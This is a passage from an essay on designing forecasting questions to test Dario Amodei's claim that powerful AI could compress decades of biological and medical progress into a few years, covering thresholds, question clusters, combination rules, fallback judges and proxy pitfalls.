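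A forecast written beforehand would also work, as long as it didn't account for powerful AI. In 2022, Metaculus collected forecasts for 30 measures as far ahead as 2122, including life expectancy in the G7 countries and deaths from infectious disease. But its forecasters allowed for advanced AI, and some expected medicine to add more than a year of remaining life expectancy each year, so their figures already include the acceleration a grader would be looking for. The United Nations' population projections are a better choice because they mostly extend past trends. In the 2024 edition, world life expectancy rises from about 73 to 77 over thirty years, so a gain of four years counts as thirty years of progress.

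The worked example below uses trends since about 2000.

### Questions that would change someone's mind

*Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) describes how Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the American intelligence services. The tournament's questions were precise, but many were too small to matter much on their own. In *Superforecasting*, published the same year, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner proposed grouping such questions into clusters. Someone who wants to know whether Korea is drifting towards war can ask about missile launches, nuclear tests and artillery fire. Together, the answers may greatly change the estimated risk of war, even if each has only a small effect.

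Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* recommends decomposition, which means splitting a hard problem into parts. Decomposing Amodei's claim gives a chain of events: powerful AI arrives, it makes discoveries, trials confirm them, and patients get the treatments. A cluster instead gathers signs that should appear together if the whole chain is working.

The best questions are those whose answers would differ most between a world where the claim is true and one where it is false. Let *p* be someone's current probability for the broad claim, *a* the chance of a yes if the claim is true, and *b* the chance of a yes if it is false. On average, learning the answer will move *p* by

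$$2p(1-p)\,|a-b|$$

Suppose someone gives Amodei's claim a 30% chance once powerful AI exists. The other probabilities in this table are also invented.

| Question | *a* | *b* | New probability after yes | After no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will regulators approve an AI-designed drug within two years of the start? | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% | 6 points |
| In year five, will half of newly approved drugs have spent under four years in human trials? | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% | 23 points |
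| Will any country's life expectancy pass 120 by year ten? | 10% | 0% | 100% | 28% | 4 points |

The dull question about trials is more useful than the other two combined. The first question would get the most headlines, but both sides expect the answer to be yes. A yes to the third would prove the point, but the answer will almost certainly be no. Questions also overlap, so another one about trial length would add much less than the one already in the set.

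In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere favours a similar method that combines several overlapping questions into an index. The method comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Sempere warns that it costs more and that forecasters can find near-identical questions dull.

### Computing the thresholds

The table shows where each measure would have to be ten years after the start. The trends are rounded, and the thresholds are illustrations.

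| Measure | Trend | 50 years of progress | 100 years of progress | What Amodei names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy | Up a month a year, from 79 | 83 | 87 | 150 |
| US cancer death rate, adjusted for age | Down 2% a year | Down 64% | Down 87% | Down 95% or more |
| Malaria deaths per person at risk | Down 3% a year | Down 78% | Down 95% | Treatment or prevention of nearly all infections |
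| US approvals of drugs that work in a new way | 20 a year | 1,000 in total | 2,000 in total | No figure |
| Time from first human trial to approval | Eight or nine years, with no steady fall | None | None | About one year |

The 2% a year for cancer is Amodei's own figure, and he uses it to argue that medicine is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, however, a 95% fall would take 148 years. Achieving it in ten years would require an acceleration factor of 15, and achieving it in five would require a factor of 30, which is above the top of his range. The official American rate fell more slowly, by about a third between 1991 and 2022, or 1.3% a year. At that pace, a 95% fall would take 229 years. His cancer forecast is therefore stronger than his general claim, and a grader should judge the two separately.

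Progress in lifespan can also be measured proportionally or in absolute terms. Amodei calls a doubling "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. Doubling 75 would bring it to 150, while adding another 35 years would bring it to 110.

Life expectancy is also slow to reflect a success. Statisticians calculate the official figure by assuming that this year's death rates at each age will last. For it to reach 150, the yearly death rate of people in their eighties and nineties would have to fall to roughly 1%, from about 5% at age 80 and over 20% at 95 today. A drug that slowed ageing in forty-year-olds could work perfectly and barely raise the figure for decades. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within the period without knowing it.

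Trial length has no past trend to extend, so its threshold has to come from what Amodei says his scenario requires. Trial length measures a bottleneck, and it is more useful as an early indicator than as part of the final judgment.

### Combining the answers and naming the judge

That leaves four measures for the verdict. If each has a 40% chance of reaching its threshold and the results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 87%, the chance that at least three do is 18%, and the chance that all four do is under 3%. If the measures rise and fall together, all three figures move towards 40%. The rule for combining the results into a verdict can matter more than any threshold, and people leave it out more often than any other part.

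Another option is to convert each result into years of progress and take the median. Suppose the decade brings 20 years of progress in life expectancy, 30 against malaria, 70 against cancer and 150 in new kinds of drug. The median is 50, so the weakest version of Amodei's claim just passes. It would fail under a rule that three of the four results must reach 50. The median at least gives an acceleration factor, here 5, that people can compare with his range of 5 to 20.

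The questions can use figures on life expectancy and cancer deaths from the US National Center for Health Statistics, malaria deaths from the World Health Organization (WHO), and new drugs from the yearly list published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The WHO re-estimates past malaria deaths in each annual report, so the starting and final figures should come from the same edition. Final data usually come out a year or more after the period they cover, and the rules should allow for that delay.

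Five biologists, named at the start along with substitutes, could decide by majority vote what to do if a data series ends or changes meaning.

### Bottlenecks as early indicators

Biologists' replies to Amodei show where to look for early evidence. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty agrees that AI will speed up biology but argues that many bottlenecks are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide about once a day. Biologists also have to test whether a plant gene will make a working protein in a bacterium, because nobody can reliably predict it.

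McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaching from a rubber gasket. Rodriques concludes that people will stay involved until a robot can notice an oily film on a dish.

Amodei accepts that experiments take time, but thinks AI could run far more of them at once and learn more from each. The dispute is then about how many steps must happen in sequence. The first CRISPR medicine won approval in 2023, eleven years after the main discovery. If a century of progress contains even two such sequences in a row, they must average five years or less to fit into a decade. McCarty leaves aside clinical trials, which are the longest step. If trials still take eight years, only treatments that enter them in the first two years can reach patients within ten, and nobody could build a second generation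 on the results of the first in that time.

Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in about nine months, but those trials could finish quickly because many volunteers caught the virus within weeks. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to wait for people to develop the disease, however well the drug works, unless researchers find an earlier sign that regulators trust.

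This suggests three indicators for the first five years: trial length, the number of diseases for which regulators accept such an early sign, and the price of making DNA. The price fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, according to McCarty, but has been flat or rising since 2020. He thinks another hundredfold fall would be one of the best ways to speed up experiments. That fall would take 22 years at the average pace since 2000, or a little over four years with an acceleration factor of 5.

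Health data from 2026 can't test the claim, because the period it covers hasn't begun and most drugs approved in 2026 entered human trials around 2018, years before ChatGPT was released. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT, finds that clinical evidence doesn't so far support the strong form of the claim. The article is a weak source, but both sides should expect that finding. The 2026 figures are more useful as part of the baseline.

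### Stating the probabilities

Amodei calls his claim a "guess" and a "basic prediction" but gives no probability. A full forecast needs at least three: the chance that the condition comes true by a given date, the chance of 50 years of progress within ten years if it does, and the chance of 100 years of progress in the same period, which can't be higher than the chance of 50. For example, someone might give the condition a 50% chance of coming true by 2035 and, if it does, give 50 years of progress a 25% chance and 100 years an 8% chance. The overall chances would then be 12.5% for 50 years and 4% for 100.

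Most people should also move their first probability estimates closer to 50%. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that when experts in his early studies were 85% confident, they were right about 65% to 70% of the time.

### Ord's objection

A forecaster can follow all eight steps and still measure the wrong event. The philosopher Toby Ord accepts a vague definition for this reason. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. He gave the same median in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin.

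A reader objected that these milestones differ from one another and that people will argue for years about whether AI has reached them. Ord agreed, but said he knew of no crisp definition that would serve his purpose, which is to estimate how long people have to make AI safe. He could instead forecast when AI will be able to replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, but he would then need another forecast of how that date relates to the deadline. The answer might also depend on the last 1% of jobs, which people may keep for reasons of legal responsibility or personal trust and which are unrelated to his concern.

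He is right that a planner shouldn't swap the deadline for a date that is merely easy to check. But leaving out the extra forecast doesn't remove the need for it. Anyone who gives a date for the vague event has already combined a view about what AI will be able to do with a view about what would follow, and nobody else can see how. Let *M* be the measurable event and *T* the one that matters:

$$P(T) = P(M)\,P(T \mid M) + P(\text{not } M)\,P(T \mid \text{not } M)$$

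Suppose *M* has a 40% chance of happening by 2035, and *T* has a 70% chance if *M* happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The chance of *T* is then 34%. A critic who thinks 34% is too high can say which of the three numbers they dispute, and a grader can score the 40% forecast in 2035.

### When the letter departs from the intent

Even when an event is well chosen, the question's wording can make it a poor test of the claim. One Metaculus question about general AI requires a system to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. A very capable AI might fail because robot hands were too clumsy or because no company saw a reason to run the test, while a much less capable one might pass by using scanners and purpose-built machinery.

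Questions about Amodei's claim could miss progress in similar ways. He suggests that AI might help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. If the best treatments appeared there first, the FDA's list would not include them. Better embryo screening could prevent most genetic disease without any new drugs. Sempere describes the same problem with automation, where a company may design a different kind of restaurant to suit machines instead of automating an existing one. A count of waiters' tasks taken over by robots would then show very little automation.

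Using several measures helps because any single one could mislead. Suppose someone in 1970 predicted that future progress would come more from computers than from rockets. We could compare the number of people who own a computer with the number who have flown in a rocket, the speed of the best computers with the distance the best rockets travel, and the cost of a calculation with the cost of lifting a kilogram into space. These comparisons are unlikely to all mislead in the same direction. But several measures can still share a fault. If patients can't get new treatments, life expectancy and deaths from cancer and malaria will all look disappointing, even if biology has advanced by a century.

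A fallback judge can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but the judge's powers should be narrow. *Forecasters What Do They Know* points out that very broad questions drive forecasters away, because they don't want to predict the whims of whoever decides the answer. The five biologists might therefore step in only if a data series ends or if at least four of them agree that a result contradicts the plain purpose of the question. If they do, they should also publish the result under the original rule.

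The last reply is to report the gap between the proxy and the target, because readers tend to forget it. Tetlock describes a tournament question about whether investigators would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters answered a different question, whether Israel had killed him, and went badly wrong. The best ones noticed that polonium could have got there in several ways. Similarly, "cancer deaths fell 64%" and "biology made fifty years of progress" are separate statements. A forecaster should estimate how likely it is that biology made fifty years of progress if cancer deaths fell 64%, and how likely it is if they didn't.

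### Twenty-five years of progress in ten

The same procedure works on the broader claim that the ten years from 2027 to 2036 will bring 25 years of progress, an acceleration factor of 2.5. The thresholds in the table below are illustrative, with recent trends as the baseline.

The measures of AI progress fit this claim worst, because none has a 25-year record. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every seven months, their original pace, 25 years of progress would take them from 16 hours to more than the age of the universe. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a less absurd threshold, but no existing test could confirm that it had been reached.

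| Kind of evidence | Threshold for 25 years of progress by the end of 2036 | Main way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Graded predictions | Half of 100 precise predictions for 2051, written in 2026 on the assumption of no speed-up, have already come true | The predictions were too cautious, so ordinary progress looks fast |
| Economic output | US output per head is 64% higher, from growth of 5.1% a year instead of 2% | It can miss new and free goods, or rise without new technology |
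| Counts of inventions | The FDA approves 500 drugs that work in a new way, instead of 200 | Minor and major advances count equally |
| Daily life | 7% of US workers would have to switch between farming, industry and services to turn the 2026 pattern into the 2036 one | Jobs can change completely within a sector, and people who stop working drop out of the figures |
| Expert panel | More than half of a panel named in 2026 says the decade changed society at least as much as 2001–2026 did | The panel's standards drift, or its members forget what 2001 was like |
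| AI capabilities | The best score on the Epoch index rises by 375 points | Tests run out, and higher scores may change little outside them |
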